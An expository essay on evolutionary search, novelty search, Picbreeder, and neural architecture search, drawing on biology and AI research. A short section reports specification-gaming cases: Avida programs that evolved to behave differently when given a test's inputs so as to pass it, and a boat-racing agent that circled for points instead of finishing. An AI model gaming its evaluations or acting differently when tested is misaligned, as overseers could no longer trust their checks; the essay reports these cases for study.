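Anatomy provides older evidence for lock-in, though biologists still argue about it. In the vertebrate eye, light passes through several layers of nerve cells before reaching the light-sensitive cells at the back of the retina. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses and squid have their light-sensitive cells at the front and no blind spot. Richard Dawkins and others have treated the vertebrate layout as a historical accident that selection can't undo, because the retina grows out of the embryonic brain and seems impossible to turn round in small, useful steps.

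Later research has weakened this example. Kristian Franze and colleagues found in 2007 that long support cells carry light through the retina much like optical fibres. The light-sensitive cells also lie next to a rich blood supply and a layer that recycles their pigment. Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued in 2022 that the vertebrate layout saves space, which matters most in small eyes.

Some of these benefits may just compensate for a flaw, since cells that guide light past an obstruction are useful only because the obstruction is there. But to call the retina a local optimum, someone would have to show that a vertebrate with the opposite layout would leave more offspring. Nobody can make that comparison, and eagles see extremely well with this layout.

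The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box, is a better example. On the left side, it runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. In the fish from which mammals descend, the corresponding nerve took a direct route to the gills, behind one of the arteries that supplied them. As necks grew longer and the heart moved away from the head, the artery pulled the nerve with it. Each extra centimetre did little harm, while a direct route would have required the embryo to develop differently.

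Defenders of the design point out that the nerve has branches to the windpipe and gullet along its way, although a shorter nerve with separate branches could presumably serve those too. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right laryngeal nerve takes the direct route, and it works. This happens only when an artery on that side develops in an unusual position, where it sometimes presses on the gullet, so selection can't favor the direct route without also favoring the misplaced artery.

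An engineer could give the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve a shorter route without moving the artery it loops around. Evolution works through changes to the instructions for building an embryo, and perhaps no single change that occurs would reroute the nerve and leave the artery in place. But nobody has measured how much the detour harms a giraffe. If it barely affects survival, the nerve is on a fitness plateau, and its route is weak evidence that evolution has missed anything important.

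### The argument from human intelligence

The human brain seems to be evidence of the opposite kind. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry credits evolution with creating the abilities of the human mind. His co-author, the AI researcher Luc Steels, considers it inevitable that developers of AI will draw on the same power. Applied to the question of what search can find, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

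1. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced human minds.
2. Engineers can run a search that is at least as good as natural selection.
3. Therefore engineers can use search to produce minds that nobody could have specified.

Few scientists doubt the first premise, which establishes that a process can produce intelligence without understanding what it is making. But a single occurrence doesn't show how likely that outcome was.

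Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life evolves on either one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion. If the universe contains enough planets, intelligent observers will exist under both hypotheses, and all of them will live on planets where evolution succeeded. Evolution's success on Earth therefore may not favour either hypothesis. If the second is true, rerunning Earth's history would almost certainly not produce intelligent life.

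Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, rather than only rarely, depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist, and our existence then supports the two hypotheses about equally. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, which strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. A notorious consequence of the second assumption is that a philosopher could be almost certain, without any astronomy, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers.

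The time that evolution took is also weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires several steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet remains habitable. Brandon Carter and later Robin Hanson showed that on the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. On those planets, a step that would normally take 10 billion years tends to take about as long as one that would normally take 10 trillion.

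Other animals provide better evidence than humans do, because any observer must belong to a lineage that evolved intelligence, whereas crows and octopuses did not have to evolve it. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated more than 500 million years ago, when their common ancestor had at most a simple nervous system, and both lines later produced animals that solve new problems. Progress from simple nerves to flexible behaviour was therefore probably not a rare accident. This evidence does not cover the steps before the split, such as the origin of complex cells, or the last step to language and technology, which only one lineage has taken.

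### The cost of repeating evolution

The second premise compares engineers with evolution, a very large process. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation nervous systems had performed from the first animals with neurons to humans. Her estimate, which she called the evolution anchor, is about 10^41 operations, or roughly 10^25 operations per second across all the animals alive at one time for about 10^16 seconds.

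By public estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger. If the computation in the largest runs quadrupled every year, closing the gap would take more than 20 years.

Cotra gave this anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, because engineers should be able to search more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution did not select for intelligence as such, and most of the animals in the count were small and under no pressure to become more intelligent. The number of offspring an animal has also provides far less information than the feedback gradient descent uses.

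The estimate may also be too low. It includes only the computation done by nervous systems, but a simulation would also have to compute the bodies, food, weather and rivals that tested them. The observer-selection problem further increases the computation needed. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, repeating the search would on average require simulating a million planetary histories.

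Language models do a great deal of intellectual work with a minute fraction of 10^41 operations, which is strong evidence that engineers don't need to repeat evolution. It is much weaker evidence that engineers could match evolution from the same starting point, because the models learn from text that people wrote and so start with much of what evolution and human culture had already produced.

### A learning system without its contents

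Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, raises a further objection in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code of a learning program and a person's experience to the training run. Nobody is born knowing calculus or how to repair an engine. In this analogy, evolution produced the program, and people acquire such skills by running it on what they see and hear.

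The size of the genome supports him. It has about 3.1 billion letters, which can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, so storing even one bit per connection would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome therefore can't list the connections individually, though it can specify how they form and change.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a related argument in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities. A brain adjusts itself an enormous number of times in one life, whereas selection adjusts the genome once per generation. Nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until humans began passing on large amounts of knowledge through culture. Pope concludes that human abilities rose rapidly because culture narrowed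 this unusual gap between what brains learned and what the next generation received, and that developers training AI systems don't face the same gap.

Both men were writing mainly about the risks of AI, but their objection also changes the argument about search. Human minds look impossible to specify because of achievements like mathematics and engineering, which came from learning and culture. Evolution may have supplied something much more compact, and engineers might be able to write an equivalent by hand. Byrnes expects them to do so, because a search over learning programs has to run a whole training process to test each one.

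One reply is that evolution supplies some contents too. A foal can stand within a couple of hours of birth, and a spider can build a web without ever having seen one. Another reply is that a compact program can still be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without being able to write down how it learns, so the learning system is still a plausible example of something that search found and people have so far been unable to specify. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, and this one would stop being true if someone produced a successful theory of the brain.

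### How learning can give a landscape a slope

A search for learning systems has one advantage over a search for fixed designs. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) by simulating organisms whose brains had 20 connections. Each connection could be right or wrong, and only an organism with all 20 right gained anything. There were 2^20, or about a million, possible settings, and all but one scored the same, so hill climbing had no intermediate improvements to follow.

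Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave a connection unset. During its life, an organism could make up to 1,000 random attempts to fill in its unset connections, stopping if it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it was likely to have. They gave it a score of 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of attempts it had left.

| Unset connections, with all the others right | Average score |
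|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

An organism with even one wrong connection in its genes always scores 1. But one with ten right and ten unset now scores much better on average than one with five right and fifteen unset. The isolated peak therefore has a slope, and selection can favour genes that are only partly correct. In a starting population of 1,000, where each gene had a 50% chance of being unset, a 25% chance of being right and a 25% chance of being wrong, about three organisms had no wrong settings. Their descendants took over within about 20 generations.

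Selection favoured organisms that had less left to learn, even though no organism passed on what it learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed this effect in 1896. It weakens near the highest score, because an organism with five unset connections scores almost as well as one with none, and in the simulation many connections stayed unset.

Even with learning, the search took many attempts. A thousand organisms with a thousand attempts each can make a million attempts per generation, almost enough to try every setting of the 20 connections once. Learning makes the search more efficient only if a learning attempt takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism, which is usually true of animals. The organism must also recognise the right combination when it finds it, so the simulation assumes a reliable evaluator.

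*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* tests a richer version of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which simulated bodies evolve while each one learns to control its own movements. Evolution favoured bodies that learned faster, so descendants acquired earlier in life the behaviour that their early ancestors had acquired late. Architecture search also trains each candidate before scoring it, so it can reward an architecture that is only roughly right, provided gradient descent can learn the rest. It can tolerate far fewer failures than Hinton and Nowlan could, because each candidate needs an entire training run.

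### Variation that isn't blind

Engineers also differ from evolution in how they produce new candidates. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect variation in such systems to be much less random than mutation.

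The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises how AI evolution differs from biological evolution. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought animals did, because developers can copy its trained weights into its successor. They can also merge the weights of two models or add a small trained module to an existing one. A language model can borrow code from public libraries and reason about which new function would be useful. The nearest biological parallel to borrowing code is the exchange of resistance genes between unrelated bacteria.

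These differences enlarge the move set. In the valley example, a double mutant arises directly in only one birth in a trillion, while an engineer who suspects that two changes belong together can make both at once. But the engineer has to suspect the right pair, because testing every pair usually takes too much compute.

The paper's comparison with mutation omits a drawback of informed variation. Ashby valued random changes because they can include moves that the designer can't see. A person or model that proposes only changes with a plausible rationale will find good ones more often, but will tend to miss those that existing knowledge gives no reason to try. The success of blind evolution is therefore weak evidence about what informed search will discover, because the two kinds of search try different changes.

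The philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a different objection in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He and Simon Friederich had argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They compare current AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, where people choose the traits and decide which individuals reproduce. Boudry is mainly concerned with whether AI systems will become selfish, but the comparison also applies to discovery, because breeders can only keep what does well on their tests.

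Müller and colleagues agree that breeding differs from evolution in the wild, but they don't regard breeding as safe. In their *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

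## Objectives that lead a search away from its goal

Almost every search discussed so far keeps the candidates that score best on a test. This works if a slightly better score usually means that a candidate is closer to the ones with the highest possible scores. If improving the score instead takes the search further from them, the score is a *deceptive objective*.

### Deceptive and rugged landscapes

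Suppose a design consists of ten yes/no choices and its score is the number of noes, except that the design with ten yeses scores 11. The only two peaks are all noes, which scores 10, and all yeses, the global optimum. From any design with two or more noes, changing a yes to a no raises the score and changing a no to a yes lowers it, so a climb ends at all noes. Steepest climbing reaches the global optimum from only 11 of the 1,024 designs, which are all yeses and the ten designs with a single no. In the equivalent landscape with thirty choices, it does so from 31 designs out of more than a billion.

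Ruggedness is a different problem from deception. If the scores are completely random, nearby scores give no clue to where the best design is, whereas in the deceptive landscape they consistently point away from it. A landscape can be rugged without being deceptive. In the rugged landscape that Papkou and colleagues mapped, for example, most simulated populations still reached a high peak.

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley define deception more loosely in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, and they blame the objective. But deception, like local optima, also depends on which moves the search can make. A search that could reverse all ten choices at once would get from the lower peak to the higher one in a single step.

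### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop using the objective to choose between candidates. Their method, *novelty search*, favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The search then repeats five steps:

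1. Run each new candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Calculate its novelty, which is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of past candidates.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed new candidates from the most novel ones.
5. Stop if any candidate has reached the goal.

Suppose robots have already stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. A robot that stops at 10 metres has a novelty of 7.5. The archive discourages the search from returning to places that earlier robots explored.

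Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A small neural network steered the robot, and they searched for good networks with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with very small networks and gradually adds units and connections. Their hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

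| How the search chose parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

A later passage of the paper gives four successes instead of three for closeness to the goal in the hard maze. With either count, this objective did no better there than choosing parents at random. Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, averaging about 18,000 tests, compared with 56,000 for the objective.

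The experiment shows that closeness to the goal was a bad score for this maze, but another objective might have worked. Distance to the goal along the corridors, for example, would not have led the search into dead ends, though the designer would have had to solve the maze before writing that score.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a search can learn from its slope about how to reach it. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it reached the ambitious goal of superhuman chess by trying to win. But it always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so even a small improvement could change who won.

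### What the descriptor has to contain

One objection to novelty search is that candidates in a large space can differ in endless ways, nearly all of them useless. On this view, the method works only if the designer knows which differences are useless and leaves them out of the descriptor.

Some of Lehman and Stanley's further tests support the objection. When they removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, a robot could be novel by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the objective solved it in 2. In another test, they used closeness to the goal as the descriptor, so two robots in different places could count as behaving identically. Novelty search then solved the original hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

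Other tests suggest that the size of the behaviour space matters less than the objection implies. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run made the descriptor 400 numbers long, yet novelty search did no worse. When the descriptor recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot ended in, novelty search took about three times as long as with exact positions but was still much more reliable than searching by the objective. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT helps by trying simple networks first, since chaotic behaviour usually requires a more complex network.

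However, all these descriptors record position, and the designers knew the goal was a position. The same is true of their experiment with two-legged robots, in which novelty search produced robots that walked further than those selected for distance. In a search for neural architectures, it is much less obvious what to record.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods use an objective, but only to compare candidates that behave alike. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known one, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The designer divides the possible descriptors into cells. The program picks a stored candidate at random, changes it, tests the result and assigns it to a cell. It keeps the new candidate if the cell is empty or contains one with a lower score. An unusual candidate can therefore survive with a poor score, and a later change to it may produce an excellent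 candidate in another cell.

Antoine Cully, Clune and Mouret used MAP-Elites to build an archive of gaits for a six-legged robot. Their descriptor recorded, on a five-level scale, how much of the time each leg touched the ground. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells, of which the search filled about 13,000. When the researchers damaged a leg, the robot could usually find a working gait within two minutes by trying some from the archive. But the number of cells grows quickly with the length of the descriptor, so a twelve-legged robot would need about 244 million.

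Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a similar archive to play video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must perform long sequences of correct actions before scoring any points, and a program that acts at random seldom returns to a promising place after leaving it. Go-Explore saves the state of the game whenever it reaches a new kind of situation. It then repeatedly loads a saved state and explores from there.

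Go-Explore's score depended heavily on how much human knowledge its descriptor contained. With a shrunken, blurry copy of the screen as the descriptor, which used little human knowledge, it averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous record. When the researchers instead used facts about the game, such as the character's position, room and keys, the average rose about 15-fold, to more than 650,000.

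### Rewarding simpler tasks

A designer can also keep the objective and add rewards for intermediate achievements. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested such rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a computer environment where small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. A program received extra processing time if it performed a logic function on its inputs. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, along with other instructions that move the data around.

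The researchers rewarded programs with more processing time, multiplying it by 32 for performing EQU and by between 2 and 16 for each of eight simpler functions. With all nine functions rewarded, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations tested more variants on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

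The objective that rewarded only EQU was mostly uninformative, since partial progress earned nothing. It may also have been somewhat deceptive, because without other rewards the programs tended to become shorter and copy themselves faster, whereas those that evolved EQU had usually become longer first.

Even with the extra rewards, fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. In one population, a mutation destroyed a program's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on that mutation. They found the same dependence in 3 of the 23 successful populations. A search that accepted only improvements could not have reached EQU this way.

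A critic could object that the researchers chose which intermediate stages to reward. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so an experiment should include them. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer still has to decide which stages to reward.

The researchers did not need to know which simpler functions would help EQU evolve. They rewarded almost every logic function of one or two inputs, with larger rewards for harder ones. In further experiments, they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Successful routes to EQU ranged from 51 to 721 genetic changes. The designers supplied related tasks and a rough measure of their difficulty, and the search found an order in which to solve them and the code to do so.

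The researchers could have specified the result, however, since they wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand. The evolved versions typically depended on about 28 instructions. Avida shows that a search can succeed with general hints about intermediate steps, but such hints are harder to give when nobody knows what the solution will be made of.

### Picbreeder

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, bred images without a list of intermediate rewards. A small neural network drew each image by calculating the colour of every point from its coordinates. The site showed 15 images at a time, a visitor picked one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue.

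Almost all images that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The earlier images in a lineage often looked nothing like the final one. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows a car whose ancestors looked like a face, an eye and a frog.

In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve existing Picbreeder images again by rewarding similarity to them. The search usually failed, even with 30,000 generations. A search that rewards resemblance to a car won't favor an image of a frog, even if a car could evolve from it. Earle and colleagues note that later work with quality-diversity methods had more success.

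Gradient descent, however, can copy the images. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used it to train a network that reproduced the skull almost exactly. They first had to rearrange the Picbreeder network into regular layers, because training failed on its original layout. So similarity to the target misled a search that made random changes to small networks, but not one that could adjust every weight of a suitable network at once.

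Picbreeder's designers did not have to specify what makes an image interesting, because the visitors already knew what faces and animals look like. Earle and colleagues replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images, and judged the resulting collection less varied and evocative than the human one. On one measure of visual variety, the AI models' collection scored 0.614, compared with 0.612 when the choices were random.

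### Does the route affect what a search finds?

Kumar and colleagues compared the two skull networks to see whether the way a search reaches a solution affects the solution's internal structure. The networks have the same layout and draw the same picture, but one came from Picbreeder and the other from gradient descent. The researchers could see how each network builds up the skull by displaying each unit's response to every point as an image.

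In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the units form a disorderly patchwork, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing one weight distorts the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms (fractured), and features that should be independent affect each other (entangled). The researchers hypothesise that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce this structure, and that the structure makes networks worse at generalising and learning new things. They attribute the difference between the copy and the original to the order in which features were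 discovered. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on the symmetry, whereas gradient descent learned the whole picture at once.

Differences other than the objective might explain the skull result. NEAT starts with small networks, and people may have preferred images that were easy to vary. A copy trained on one picture also has no examples of an open mouth from which to learn that mouths can move. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much NEAT contributed. But they point out that when Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to target images directly, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed objective matters too.

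The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and they say its mechanisms might have become unified or might just cover more cases.

Gradient descent can also find unified structures. The network for modular addition described earlier learned to use the same few waves for every sum. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes a broader case with transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on artificial sequences with independent parts. In one test, representing the parts separately would take 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for representing them jointly. Separate representations are evidence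 against entanglement, but they don't rule out fractured mechanisms elsewhere in a network.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference between such networks matters for later learning. They repeatedly trained networks to change part of an image and then change it back, for example by opening and closing the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the image. The Picbreeder networks suffered less damage than ordinary gradient-trained copies. This advantage disappeared when the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, which didn't fit the network's structure.

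Most of the successful changes came from varying a weight in the Picbreeder network, which may have favoured that network. But it also did better on two changes that the researchers created with an image-editing model. These are small image networks, and both researchers helped propose the original hypothesis, so independent tests on larger models would be more convincing.

Their experiments also suggest that open-ended search isn't essential. When they trained new networks by gradient descent and rewarded them for imitating the Picbreeder networks' internal structure, the new networks forgot less than ordinary copies. This method needs a good network to imitate, but *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a more general training objective that encourages regular internal patterns. If it works widely, designers could obtain the structure without repeating an open-ended search.

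### High scores for the wrong thing

A deceptive objective still gives its highest score to a candidate the designer wants. An evaluator with an error can give high scores to candidates the designer doesn't want, and a powerful search is likely to find them because they look like improvements.

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in the Avida study, once tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the program's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the program if it was faster than its ancestor. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed.

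In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Searches for variety can go wrong in a similar way. When Earle and colleagues gave their AI models many different personalities, the collection of images became more diverse but also contained more noisy and nondescript images. The researchers suspect that some were adversarial, meaning the images exploited errors in how the models interpret images.

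Random error in the scores can be enough to mislead a search. Suppose a search tests 1,000 equally good architectures, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best measured score will on average be about 0.065 too high, so the search will appear to have found an improvement where none exists. Training and testing the winner again with new random numbers would reveal the mistake. Repeating the boat race would not reveal its flawed objective, because the boat would earn its extra points every time.

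## Architecture search in spaces that people define

Anyone who runs an automated search for network architectures must first choose the search space, the moves allowed within it and the score used to compare candidates. Sutton and Brooks disagreed in March 2019 about how much such choices matter. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation had outlasted methods built on human knowledge. Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only moved their knowledge to a different part of the system.

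### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning, writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all built their knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off until somebody applied search or learning with far more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods for discovering things.

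The roboticist Rodney Brooks took his main counterexample from vision. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each position. People designed this feature, and Brooks thinks learning it from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He adds that most new problems still need a person to design the network and its training, so he calls it "sleight of hand" to claim that AI succeeds without people. His other objections concern the cost of data, chips and electricity.

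Later work on vision partly supports each of them. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has much less built-in knowledge of position than a convolutional network. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after pre-training on 1.3 million images, but better after pre-training on 300 million. Built-in knowledge mattered less as data and computation grew, as Sutton would expect. But people designed the Vision Transformer too, by adapting an architecture made for text.

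NAS is a more direct test, because it leaves part of the structure to a search. If Sutton's lesson extends to architectures, searches with enough computation should find better structures than people do, and their success should depend less and less on how people define the space. If Brooks is right, the choice of space should matter more than the choice of search method.

### Three ways to run the loop

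The best-known NAS methods date from 2016 to 2019, and researchers tested them mostly on small image-recognition tasks. Their results don't describe how developers build today's largest models. The methods all repeat the same steps: propose an architecture, train it, score it on data held back from training, and use the score to improve the next proposals.

To keep the space manageable, designers usually let the search choose only a *cell*, a block of a few operations, and stack copies of it in a fixed pattern. In NAS-Bench-201, a widely used test space, a cell has six connections with five options for each, such as a convolution, average pooling or no connection. That makes 5^6 = 15,625 architectures, so specifying one takes only about 14 bits. People chose everything else, including the five options and the arrangement of the 15 cells.

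Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used reinforcement learning to make the proposals. A controller network describes an architecture one choice at a time, drawing each choice at random from probabilities that it calculates. The accuracy of the trained architecture is the controller's reward, *R*. The controller is then updated by an amount proportional to *R* − *b*, where *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes the same choices more likely if *R* is above *b* and less likely if it is below. Their search trained 12,800 architectures, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at a time.

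Esteban Real and colleagues used a population instead of a controller. Their method, *regularized evolution*, draws a few architectures at random from the population, copies the best of them with a random change, and trains the copy. The copy then replaces the oldest member of the population, whatever that member's score. Discarding by age limits the effect of noise in the scores, because an architecture that scored well by luck is soon removed and each of its descendants is trained and scored separately. In 2018 an architecture found by this method, AmoebaNet, set a record on ImageNet, then the standard image-recognition test.

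DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses gradient descent and avoids training each candidate separately. It puts all the options on every connection at once and gives each option *o* an adjustable number *α_o*. For an input *x*, the connection outputs the weighted sum

Σ *p_o* · *o*(*x*), where *p_o* = exp(*α_o*) / Σ exp(*α*).

A small change in *α* makes a small change in the network's error, so gradient descent can adjust these numbers along with the ordinary weights. At the end, the program keeps the option with the largest weight. This method cuts the computation to a few GPU-days, but it scores a mixture of options and then keeps only one of them. If three options have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the final network keeps the first and drops the other two, which made up 60 per cent of the mixture that was scored.

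### When random search does as well

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared such methods with random search on one image task and one text task. On both, random search that stopped training poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a popular reinforcement-learning method. When they also let the random candidates share one set of trained weights, as ENAS does, random search produced the best architecture-search result then known on the text task.

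They also examined whether other researchers could repeat published searches. None of the searches in the papers they surveyed could be repeated exactly, because even the papers that released code left out the random seeds. Most papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single run, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a lucky run.

Random search can rival elaborate methods if nearly every architecture in the space is good. This seems true of the space DARTS searches. Antoine Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it and reported in 2020 that the best and worst differed by less than 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. They found that the training procedure and the fixed arrangement of cells mattered more than the details the search chose.

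The elaborate methods may also have optimised a misleading score. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) found that popular methods all favoured cells about as wide and shallow as the space allowed, with most operations connected directly to the cell's inputs. Such cells learn quickly. The searches scored candidates early in training, so they favoured fast learning, although their designers wanted high final accuracy. When Shu and colleagues randomly rewired the cells, the originals learned faster than the rewired versions but did not reliably do better on new images. Changing the operations while keeping the connections made almost no difference to the speed of learning.

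Random search does much worse when the desired architectures are rare. Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, looked for networks that combined high accuracy with little computation. In their main space, each of 14 positions holds one of two kinds of block or nothing. The networks that need the least computation have mostly empty positions, but all 14 are empty in only about one of every 4.8 million random draws.

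Their local search went through the positions in random order, tried every option at each, and kept the best. It clearly beat random search and nearly matched two evolutionary algorithms. Yet on NAS-Bench-101, a space of about 423,000 architectures, the same methods performed almost equally well. How search methods compare therefore also depends on the space and the goal.

### Hill climbing with a complete map

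Because other researchers had already trained every architecture in NAS-Bench-201 and recorded the scores, White and colleagues could run local search from each of the 15,625 architectures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they report that local search reached the best architecture after training 127 architectures on average. Testing architectures in random order would take about 7,800.

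The table gives their results for steepest climbing on three image collections and on a fourth landscape in which they replaced every score with a random number. The last column shows what share of climbs would reach the best architecture if climbs ended at each local optimum equally often.

| Scores | Local optima | Climbs that reached the best architecture | Expected with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
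| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 47.4% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29 | 58.5% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 47 | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Each architecture has 24 neighbours, so the formula *n*/(*s* + 1) predicts 625 local optima for unrelated scores, and the random landscape had 616. Real scores produce far fewer because architectures that differ in one operation tend to have similar accuracy. Many more climbs end at the best architecture than at an average local optimum, and the high peaks in Papkou and colleagues' map of a bacterial gene showed a similar pattern.

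The figure of 127 needs some caution. For climbs on CIFAR-100 that take the first improvement they find, the 2020 paper lists a single local optimum and a success rate of 100 per cent. Unless the scores were different, these results contradict the 29 local optima in the table, because a climb that starts at one of the other 28 can't leave it. The main finding doesn't depend on these results, because a search that succeeds 58.5 per cent of the time needs fewer than two climbs on average.

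Many of the apparent local optima came from noise in how architectures were scored. *Exploring the loss landscape in neural architecture search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2021) describes the landscape as "near-convex", or close to a single smooth bowl of error, once the noise is reduced to a minimum. On CIFAR-10, White and colleagues counted 55 local optima with ordinary scores and 21 with the noise reduced. A designer could therefore remove about 60 per cent of them by measuring each architecture more carefully, without adding new moves. More careful measurement requires more training per candidate, however, and it did not always help. On ImageNet-16-120, the noisiest dataset, every method did worse with less noise.

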